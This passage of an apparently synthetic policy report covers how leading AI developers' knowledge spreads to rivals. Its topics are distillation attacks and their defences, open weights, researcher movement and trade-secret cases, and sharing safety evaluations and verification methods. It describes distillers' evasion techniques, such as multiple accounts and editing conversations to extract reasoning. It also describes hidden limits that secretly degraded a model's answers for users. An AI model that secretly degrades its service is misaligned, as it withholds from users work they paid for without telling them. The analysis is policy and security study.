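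By mid-October, the US government had also not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on that list. Hansen was still calling for such sanctions a month later. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

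### What open weights add

A rival that downloads a model's weights gets more than it could buy through a paid service. It can run the model on its own chips indefinitely, with no account that a provider could close. It can collect unlimited outputs, including the full reasoning. It can also read the exact probability of every possible next token, which allows the original kind of distillation, a more informative method than training on output text alone.

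The rival can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it from the released weights. A developer that starts from the largest K2-Horizon model, for example, avoids pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used both open weights and model outputs to make its small R1 models, fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight models on outputs from R1. A rival can also study the weights for clues to how the original developer built and trained the model.

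A developer that already has an equally good model gains little from another set of weights except those clues, but a company with a few hundred chips may gain a model it could not have trained itself.

American companies also benefit from open weights. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb and DoorDash don't compete with AI developers, but Cursor competes with the leading companies' coding tools, so an open model is closer to a development input for its maker. The leading American developers can also copy methods from these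 releases.

The House chairs treat the use of Chinese models as a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Zhou describes two pending measures with a similar purpose. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using a long list of Chinese models and any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. If these measures pass, an American company that starts from a Chinese model to save money could lose government customers.

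### What protection costs ordinary users

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by about 90–99%. The remaining data may still be enough for a determined rival. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 15 billion. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. The comparison is crude, because many exchanges were probably repetitive, and the remaining data may contain less useful reasoning.

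The measures protect different things and put the cost on different people. The last two columns are partly inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | What it protects | Cost to ordinary users | How a rival may get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised or encrypted reasoning | The steps behind an answer | They can't check how the model reached it | Train on summaries, or make the model print the reasoning |
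| Blocks and usage limits | Large volumes of output | Some harmless requests fail | Spread requests over many accounts |
| Customer checks | Access by named rivals | Paperwork and less privacy | Buy exchanges from a third party |
| Secretly altered answers | The quality of the copied data | Worse answers without any warning | Compare answers from several accounts |
| Delayed release | Everything about the model | Nobody outside can use it yet | Use a competitor's model |

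Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how protecting Claude's reasoning affects software developers. The newest Claude models return an error if a customer edits the earlier part of a conversation but sends back the encrypted reasoning that followed it. Distillers use such edits to extract reasoning, but honest developers also make them, for instance to shorten a long conversation. Those developers have to either change their software or drop the old reasoning, and dropping it can use significantly more tokens.

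Blocking suspicious requests has little effect on most users. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that the company has charged for blocked requests since late September. At a rate of 0.1%, a business that sends a million harmless requests would pay for about 1,000 that were blocked. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounts to trillions of tokens. A company with less money may be more reluctant to turn away paying customers.

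Customer checks are hardest on people with few alternatives. In February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers most often used these routes to create fraudulent accounts. Checks also don't stop rivals from using exchanges that someone else collected. SenseTime allegedly bought its data from vendors whose users had reached Claude through other companies' apps. Martindale calls this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

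The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer under suspicion would also get worse answers and have no way to find out. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced related hidden limits that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at some AI development work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day later, Willison quoted an apology in which Anthropic called hidden limits "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make them visible. Visible limits are easier for distillers to probe, but they allow honest users to complain or switch to another model.

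When one company protects its model, it can also push distillers towards its competitors. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic's own loss was smaller, but Zhipu still had other models to distill.

Delaying a model's release gives the most protection against distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has not made generally available. The protection ends almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But delay also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling API access.

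For open weights, delay is the only one of these measures that works, since a company can't check customers or block requests when a model runs on someone else's computers. How long to wait depends on which other open models are available. If an equally capable one already exists, a rival can use it as a teacher or starting point, so a second release adds much less. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to ten months, so a leader that publishes a model's weights after about a year would usually give a frontier rival little help.

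## Researchers and engineers

A leader can delay releasing its models and keep its data private, but the people who built the models know a great deal about how they did it and can take another job. The leader may also want to send staff abroad, teach foreign students or host visitors. People call all of this "sharing talent", although some forms help a rival far more than others. Most of the evidence on job moves and lawsuits is about rival companies, while the debates over visas and travel are about rival states.

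### Four kinds of sharing

| What the leader does | What the recipient gains | What the leader loses | What knowledge travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches general skills | People who can use and adapt AI | Teachers' time | Mostly textbook methods |
| Funds research posts abroad | A working research group | Money | The group's own results, and experience of running projects |
| Lends or exchanges staff | Expert help for a fixed time | The staff's work while they are away | Know-how, in both directions |
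| Lets people join competitors | The person's future work | The same work, and exclusive access to what the person knows | Working knowledge of unpublished methods |

General teaching is usually the safest way to share expertise. An engineer who learns to adapt an open model for a clinic in Nairobi learns little that a frontier rival lacks. China already has many people with basic training. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). A doctorate is less safe, and more like a long staff exchange than a course, because the student may spend five years working beside leading researchers on unsolved problems.

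A leader that pays for research posts abroad can choose the topic and learn from the results, but it can't control where the researchers work afterwards. If the best jobs nearby are at a rival, the leader may be training the rival's future staff.

The risk of lending staff depends more on the project than on the person. An engineer who helps a ministry run a translation model reveals almost nothing useful to a competing developer, but the same engineer could save that developer weeks by recognising what is wrong with a failing training run.

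When researchers leave the leader for a rival, the rival can gain much more, relative to its size, than the leader loses. Suppose a leader with 1,000 equally good researchers loses ten of them to a rival with 200. The leader's research staff shrinks by 1% and the rival's grows by 5%. The rival also gains whatever the ten know about the leader's methods.

### Know-how that documents leave out

In the best-known study of tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser first built in Canada. No team succeeded from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success. For example, the circuit diagram did not show where to put a large capacitor, and builders who chose the most convenient place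 ended up with a wire too long for the laser to work. Those who copied the layout of a working laser avoided the problem, sometimes without knowing why the layout mattered.

AI engineers have similar knowledge, such as how far back to restart a run that keeps failing. They also know what their company tried without success, which rarely appears in a paper. A rival that hires one of them can skip some of those experiments. This could save a lot of compute because, according to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

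Software is easier to copy than a laser because every copy of a program is exact. Strong teams can also work out much of the tacit knowledge they lack, as academics did when they came close to AlphaFold 2's performance within seven months. Lacking this knowledge therefore probably delays a capable rival by months and a weak one by much longer.

### What hiring does for the new employer

Economists have measured what firms gain from hiring their competitors' former staff, though mostly outside AI. Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov reported in 2012 that Danish manufacturers became more productive after hiring from more productive firms. The average gain was equivalent to about 0.35% a year, and it was larger when the new staff were more skilled. In a 2003 study of semiconductor engineers, Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu found that a firm was more likely to learn from a new engineer's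 former employer if the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's own. Hiring an engineer may therefore help a rival most in the areas where it is weakest.

A company doesn't always lose out when a researcher leaves for another firm. Ulrich Kaiser, Hans Christian Kongsted and Thomas Rønde found in 2015 that Danish firms patented more after a researcher joined them. The researcher's former employer also patented more if the new employer held patents, perhaps because former colleagues kept exchanging ideas. This is encouraging for a government that wants more innovation overall, but less so for a company trying to stay ahead of the firm its researcher joined.

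None of these studies covers frontier AI developers, where one person may direct experiments that cost many millions of dollars. Averages from Danish industry could badly understate the effect of losing such a person. But the studies could also overstate the benefit of hiring, because firms that are already improving may find it easier to attract good staff.

### Microsoft Research Asia

In 1998, Microsoft opened the Beijing research laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia. It is probably the best example of a leading company paying for research jobs in a country that later became a rival of the company's home country.

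The laboratory's most famous result is ResNet, a 2015 design for image recognition. Very deep neural networks had been hard to train, and ResNet made them easier by adding shortcuts that carry information past some layers. ChatGPT, Gemini and AlphaFold use the same basic idea. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), citing the journal Nature, describes the ResNet paper as the most cited research of this century.

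ResNet's four inventors soon left Microsoft Research Asia. Kaiming He went to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States and now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined the Chinese image-recognition company Megvii, and Shaoqing Ren helped found Momenta, a Chinese company that makes self-driving software. The laboratory's other former members include Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Tang Xiao'ou, who co-founded SenseTime.

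Publication made the ResNet idea available to everyone, including Microsoft's American competitors, while much of the laboratory's know-how went to Chinese companies. The United States gained a great deal from the research, and some of the people trained there would surely have had successful careers without Microsoft. But Microsoft decided to open the laboratory when few Chinese companies could compete with it. A similar laboratory opened in Beijing today would train people whom DeepSeek or Alibaba could hire immediately.

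### Where leading researchers train and work

The most recent large survey is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 researchers who had papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and compared them with a smaller sample from 2022. They treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin.

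| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each American-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

China now trains and employs more of these researchers than the United States does, but in the 2025 sample it still had a net loss of 1,729 researchers through migration, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145.

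The survey covers only people who publish at one conference. Leading American companies publish much less than they used to, so the survey probably misses many of the engineers who know the most valuable secrets. Publishing less may also be one reason Google, which had the most authors of any institution in 2022, had fewer than Peking University by 2025.

Which country is ahead depends on the measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still ranks the United States first for AI talent, counting both researchers and developers. It also reports that the number of these workers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, which implies that about half of the total decline happened in that year.

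Most Chinese-origin AI researchers already working in America have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, 10 had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot later made the Muon optimizer work on very large models, and American start-ups now build on its open-weight Kimi models.

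American training is useful but not essential for a strong Chinese laboratory. Rogelberg (2026) describes a study which found that about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had studied at American institutions, and that most of those had returned to China. The study calls this a "one-way knowledge transfer". But about three quarters of the researchers had not studied in the United States.

Pay probably helps American companies keep researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay for the very top researchers at over $30 million.

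Chinese companies have also started to compete for top researchers. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cites a Chinese news report that Guo Daya's pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. Because ByteDance hired Guo from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, offers like this can spread methods within China even if no one returns from America.

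### Ways to keep people or their knowledge

Companies use the first four controls in the table, and governments use the last two.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty | Copying files or revealing specific secrets | Use of general skill and judgement | Small |
| Non-compete clause | Work for a rival for a set period | Work for the rival afterwards | Fewer people want the job |
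| Paid leave | Early use of the newest secrets | Knowledge that stays useful for longer | A salary for no work |
| Trade-secret suit | Use of material that the company can prove someone took | Anything hard to trace | Lawyers and months of delay |
| Visa limits | Work by foreigners inside the country | Their work for a rival at home | The work they would have done |
| Exit controls | Moves and visits abroad | Papers, messages and earlier departures | Isolation from foreign colleagues |

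*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, law firm guidance by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends giving employees access only to what their jobs require. When employees leave, it recommends recovering their devices, checking system logs and asking for a sworn statement. It also advises having new employees confirm that they have brought no confidential material with them, which protects the company if their former employer sues.

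A non-compete clause goes further by stopping someone from working for a competitor. China allows such clauses for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. California has refused to enforce almost all of them since 1872, so they are of little use to the many AI companies based there. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom to change employers helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology industry around Boston, because it let good ideas spread quickly between firms.

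Michigan is a better test, because it began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors in Michigan afterwards changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. Later research by Marx and colleagues found that the repeal also encouraged inventors to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes. A control that keeps some people with their employer can therefore drive others out of the region.

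Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes to make some staff in Britain wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a competitor. Most methods stay exclusive for only a few months after a product's launch, so much of what those people knew would be out of date by the end of the leave, though they would still be skilled at designing experiments. A year's leave for someone on $30 million is also very expensive, even for Google.

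Trade-secret suits have become more common among AI companies. Lawyers told Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that this is because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI technology is weak.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 for allegedly stealing trade secrets. Li had planned to join OpenAI. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code.

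In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI but let xAI revise it. Lin wrote that xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

xAI tried again and lost on 15 June. Lin reasoned that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. This time the dismissal was final, and Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* notes that xAI cannot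 refile the suit.

Secrets may still have left xAI despite the outcome. Lin had to decide whether xAI had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used them, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Li faced a separate civil case and a criminal investigation. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, pointed out in February that answering questions in the civil case could help prosecutors, while staying silent could let xAI ask the court to infer that Li's answers would have been damaging.

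xAI's suit against OpenAI took about nine months, longer than competitors have recently needed to match a new model. Even if xAI had won, many of the methods at issue might have been common knowledge by then. A company has a better chance of succeeding when it can trace files to its competitor. Waymo, Google's driverless-car sister company, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he founded a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million.

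### Travel controls in China

China has started to treat leading AI staff as a national asset. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that some senior staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By late September, Bloomberg's sources said the same requirement applied to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, even for short trips. The rules do not ban all travel, and it was unclear how many families they covered.

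New national rules that took effect on 15 September may also prevent Chinese citizens who break technology export rules from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that officials could interpret the rules very broadly.

Exit controls can protect tacit knowledge, which a ban on exporting files cannot, because they keep the people who have it in the country. But researchers who anticipate the controls may leave before they apply. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious Chinese researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying at home and going abroad. Someone who leaves at 22 takes no company secrets, but China loses the work that person would have done there later. The controls could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, since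 they might not be able to leave again.

### Whether to keep foreign researchers out

Supporters of visa limits argue that a leading country shouldn't train people who will later work for its rival. The cases of DeepSeek's returnees and Yang Zhilin support this concern. Visitors can also learn a method without copying any files, so confidentiality rules may not be enough.

Opponents reply that the leader needs these people more than it needs to keep them from its rival. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list in which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites an analysis in The Economist, which found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Ma wants the United States to withdraw a 2020 order that restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers.

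As a rough comparison, suppose the United States had barred all 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and all of them had worked in China instead. China would have had 100 researchers rather than 10, though none with American experience. The ban would have weakened China only if each of the ten returnees was worth more to it than ten researchers who had never left. The United States would also have lost 87 researchers. If each of those is valued the same as a researcher who had never left China, a returnee would have to be worth nearly 19 such researchers for the ban to improve the United States' relative position.

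The answer depends heavily on how many people return. If half did, the first threshold would fall from ten to two and the second from nearly 19 to three. Everyone in the sample also already worked in the United States in 2019, and new arrivals may be more likely to leave now that China has more good jobs. One founder like Yang could be worth more than 19 ordinary researchers, although a government can rarely identify such a person at 22.

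Excluding researchers can fail, as it did with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. The United States withdrew his security clearance in 1950 over suspected communist ties, prevented him from leaving for five years, and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program. Exclusion can also fail because companies move the work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to limits on skilled-worker visas by hiring more staff in other countries, including China.

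Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal ban. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. China also struggles to attract foreign researchers, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The United States may therefore be giving up an advantage that China can't easily gain, except by keeping more of its own graduates.

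Broad entry limits seem hard to justify while most of the researchers and engineers who arrive stay. A leader gives up less if it protects particular secrets by deciding who works on which project. RAND's higher security levels require this for staff of every nationality. American export law, which can treat telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as an export, is also narrower than a visa ban.

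### If AI does the research

AI that can do research could make people a less important input. A leader with enough chips could then run many copies of a model instead of hiring, and a rival would gain less by recruiting the leader's engineers.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this has not happened yet. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Because the 88% figure counts changes rather than hours, the amount of human work could fall a great deal while the percentage stayed high. A change approved after one short comment may count the same as one that took an engineer a week.

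A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more confident, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. He made the claim in an interview described in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the effect grew quickly or the two accounts are based on different measures.

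Engineering projects provide stronger evidence that AI can replace staff. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. But engineers rewriting a program can check the new version against the old one. Experience probably matters most when researchers choose which training method to try next, where they have no such reference.

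Salaries of $30 million also suggest that companies don't expect to replace their best researchers soon. AI may make these researchers more valuable, because someone with good judgement can now direct far more work. Junior engineers who mainly write code are in a weaker position.

Smaller teams could also make each departure more damaging. If a leader needs 100 people to do what once took 1,000, each of them probably knows more about how the whole system works. A rival with plenty of chips and capable AI could then learn more from hiring one of them than from hiring one of the original 1,000.

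## Safety research, evaluations and verification methods

Many researchers and officials think a leader in AI can safely share knowledge about AI safety, even with a rival. This knowledge includes training methods that make models behave better, evaluations of what models can do and how they behave, and verification methods that let outsiders check a developer's claims. The leader may benefit when a rival's systems become safer, because an accident in the rival's country could harm the leader too. But some safety methods also make models more useful, and some tests contain facts that governments keep secret. The rivals in this section are mostly states, especially the United States and China, but they also include American companies that exchange safety information with one another.

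### The nuclear locks

The best-known precedent is the United States' sharing of basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These devices keep a nuclear weapon locked until someone enters a code that higher command controls. The United States was adopting them itself at the time. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

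The disclosure reduced the risk of an accidental nuclear war and gave Soviet forces little they could use against Americans, because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate. Unlike the bargains over restraint described earlier, it benefited the United States even without a Soviet promise in return.

An engineer could also explain the coded switch in an early lock without describing the warhead or revealing any codes. Designers later built the locks deep into the warhead, so that a thief could not bypass them without disabling the weapon. A full explanation of a later lock would have revealed much more about the warhead.

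Besides simplicity, a history of contact between American and Soviet experts helped, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The lack of such contact later impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness, raising the overall risk.

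RAND has the same worry about AI, and compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. Suppose a rival's military AI system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and the rival uses it 1,000 times a year. If a shared safety method cuts the failure rate to one in 5,000, but the rival trusts the system enough to use it 10,000 times a year, the expected number of dangerous failures each year rises from one to two. The worry is weaker if the rival would have used the system just as much without the method.

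### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together. They consider four risks:

- The work may advance the frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones.
- It may help the rival more than the leader, which is a differential gain.
- It may expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
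- It may give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Differential gain | Exposing other secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Small if both sides check only agreed facts | Possible in data centres and chip design | A hidden flaw could let a partner cheat |
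| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable with a careful choice of topic | Countries may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since most tools have many uses | Possible, but harder to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible through testing techniques | Likely for weapons and hacking | Testers may need privileged access to models |

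Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. The risks vary a great deal within each of the harder areas, so they don't advise governments to avoid those areas altogether.

### Checking claims and writing standards

Verification is easier because it usually tests a claim someone has already made. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, an auditor only has to confirm or refute that claim, which reveals less than finding out what the developer really used.

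This kind of check works well for the amount of compute in a training run. Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs to 10^26 operations, and a developer reports that it used 10,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the run cannot have exceeded about 5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who has counted the chips and confirmed the dates doesn't need to know the algorithm, the data or how efficiently the developer used its hardware, but would still need a way to rule out hidden chips elsewhere.

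Rival states have designed limited checks on each other before. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites, which helped arms control negotiations. The Open Skies Treaty later allowed member countries to fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide its own. These rules let both sides know in advance how much a flight could reveal.

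AI verification can still leak secrets. An inspector in a data centre may learn about its security systems, and engineers who want to build checks into chips may need detailed knowledge of the hardware. A dishonest partner could also plant a flaw in the verification system that lets that partner pass inspections while breaking the rules. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

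Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what the participants already know, so writing them shouldn't advance the state of the art or teach a rival much. The United States and China could agree on what an incident report should contain without describing how any model works. They could also agree on how to judge companies' safety frameworks. Several leading Western developers have published such frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in 2024.

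The United States might even learn more than it teaches. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing. The main danger with protocols is political, because governments and companies often try to turn international standards to their own advantage, and a standard that everyone can accept may be too vague to improve safety.

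Both analyses favour cooperation on protocols. RAND suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters, while Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could also do technical research on verification. Whether technical cooperation is wise probably depends on the verification method. Counting chips seems suitable for joint work because it requires little sensitive information. RAND's caution is more persuasive for checks that depend on the internal design of advanced chips.

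### Shared infrastructure

Infrastructure, which includes the computers and software that researchers use for safety work, is harder to share safely because most of it has other uses. For example, several countries could build a research cluster for experiments on very large models. A safety team could use it to study why a model deceives people, but another team could use the same chips to train a harmful system.

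Bucknall and colleagues point out that partners can watch what happens on a shared system, so a rival could not easily gain a large advantage there unnoticed. But a rival could copy the software to its own cluster, where its partners would see nothing. A general software package may not add much to existing public tools, in which case it is a much smaller concern than the chips.

### Evaluation tools and test questions

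Governments already share some evaluation software. In a 2024 pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both programs send tasks to a model, record its answers and score them. The participants tested models' general knowledge, tendency to invent facts and performance in several languages. None of these tests required weapons secrets. China was not a member of the network, so the exercise is weak evidence about how rivals would be willing to cooperate.

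The tests are more sensitive than the software that runs them. Publishing the questions can spoil a test, because they may end up in the training data of later models even if the developers don't intend to cheat. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a test without having seen them before. If it has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions, its score rises to 70%, since it also gets half of the rest right.

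Published test questions can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. A model that has memorised answers about dangerous biology will look more capable than it is. One that has learned to refuse a published list of harmful requests may look safer than it is, because it may still comply with similar requests that aren't on the list. A leader can reduce the problem by sharing the method and a few sample questions and keeping the other questions private. Bucknall and colleagues also cite early evidence that evaluators can build secure systems to keep test data private.

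Evaluations can also help a rival improve its models. Evaluators use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance. One of these, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers later wrote it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A test also gives a developer something to aim for. If a program grades the answers, the developer can use the test as a reinforcement-learning environment. RAND gives the example of a hacking test, which a rival could use to train the abilities that the test was meant to detect.

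Tests of dangerous capabilities may also reveal sensitive information about fields other than AI. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would focus on the steps that amateurs find hardest and need correct answers, so it would be useful to people trying to make one. Similarly, researchers who estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's networks may need to know where those networks are weak. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for false or biased content much less sensitive.

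### When safety work makes models more capable

These four areas leave out the training methods that make a model behave well. Such methods often have a capability externality, meaning that safety work improves what AI can do as a side effect. The classic example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

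OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT showed that training with human feedback can make a language model both safer and more useful. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The new models also made fewer false statements and produced less toxic text. The small model lacked some of GPT-3's knowledge, so the raters' preference doesn't mean that the method can replace a hundredfold increase in compute for every task. But the method made language models much easier to sell, and a competing company could use it for the same purpose.

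RAND points out that human feedback can train a model to support freedom and equality or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. This training method teaches a model to satisfy whoever gives the feedback, so sharing it makes a rival's models better behaved only by the rival's own standards.

Capability gains from other safety work can be harder to foresee. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, partly so that developers can check whether a model is safe. According to RAND, some of their discoveries have inspired more efficient network designs. For example, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will come next. The designers of H3, an alternative to the Transformer, then tested their own network for this ability.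 More efficient designs especially help a rival with few chips.

### Measuring the side effect

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that researchers report capability externalities alongside improvements in safety. It recommends choosing goals that don't depend on general ability. Truthfulness is a poor choice by this standard, because a model that knows more will usually produce more true statements. Calibration is a better choice. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time on answers to which it assigns 80% confidence.

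Researchers' own assessments of how their work affects capabilities can be of limited use. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which studies how AI can learn from people with different expertise, says the work does not directly advance capabilities on any applied task, but acknowledges that better models of human preferences may lead to further capability gains. This doesn't tell a leader whether the gain is 1% or 50%.

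*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety tests with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose strongly with capability and training compute, so a developer could improve them just by building a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* also argues that researchers have reason to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications. Before sharing a method, a leader should therefore check what it does rather than rely on the name of the team that produced it.

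However, a correlation across models doesn't show how much a particular safety method raises capability. A leader could measure this by training models with and without the method, as it would for a dataset, and comparing both their safety and their capability. Suppose the method raises a safety score from 60 to 70 and also improves capability as much as 20% more compute would. If 20% more compute alone would have raised the safety score to 66, only four of the ten points come from the method's benefit beyond general capability gains. Sharing the method would give a rival those four points, but also a 1.2-fold gain in effective compute.

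This comparison is more demanding than asking whether a method makes models safer. It may be too strict if, for example, the rival already has an equally capable model that is dangerously unreliable, because the leader may then want all ten points, whatever their cause.

### A warning about written reasoning

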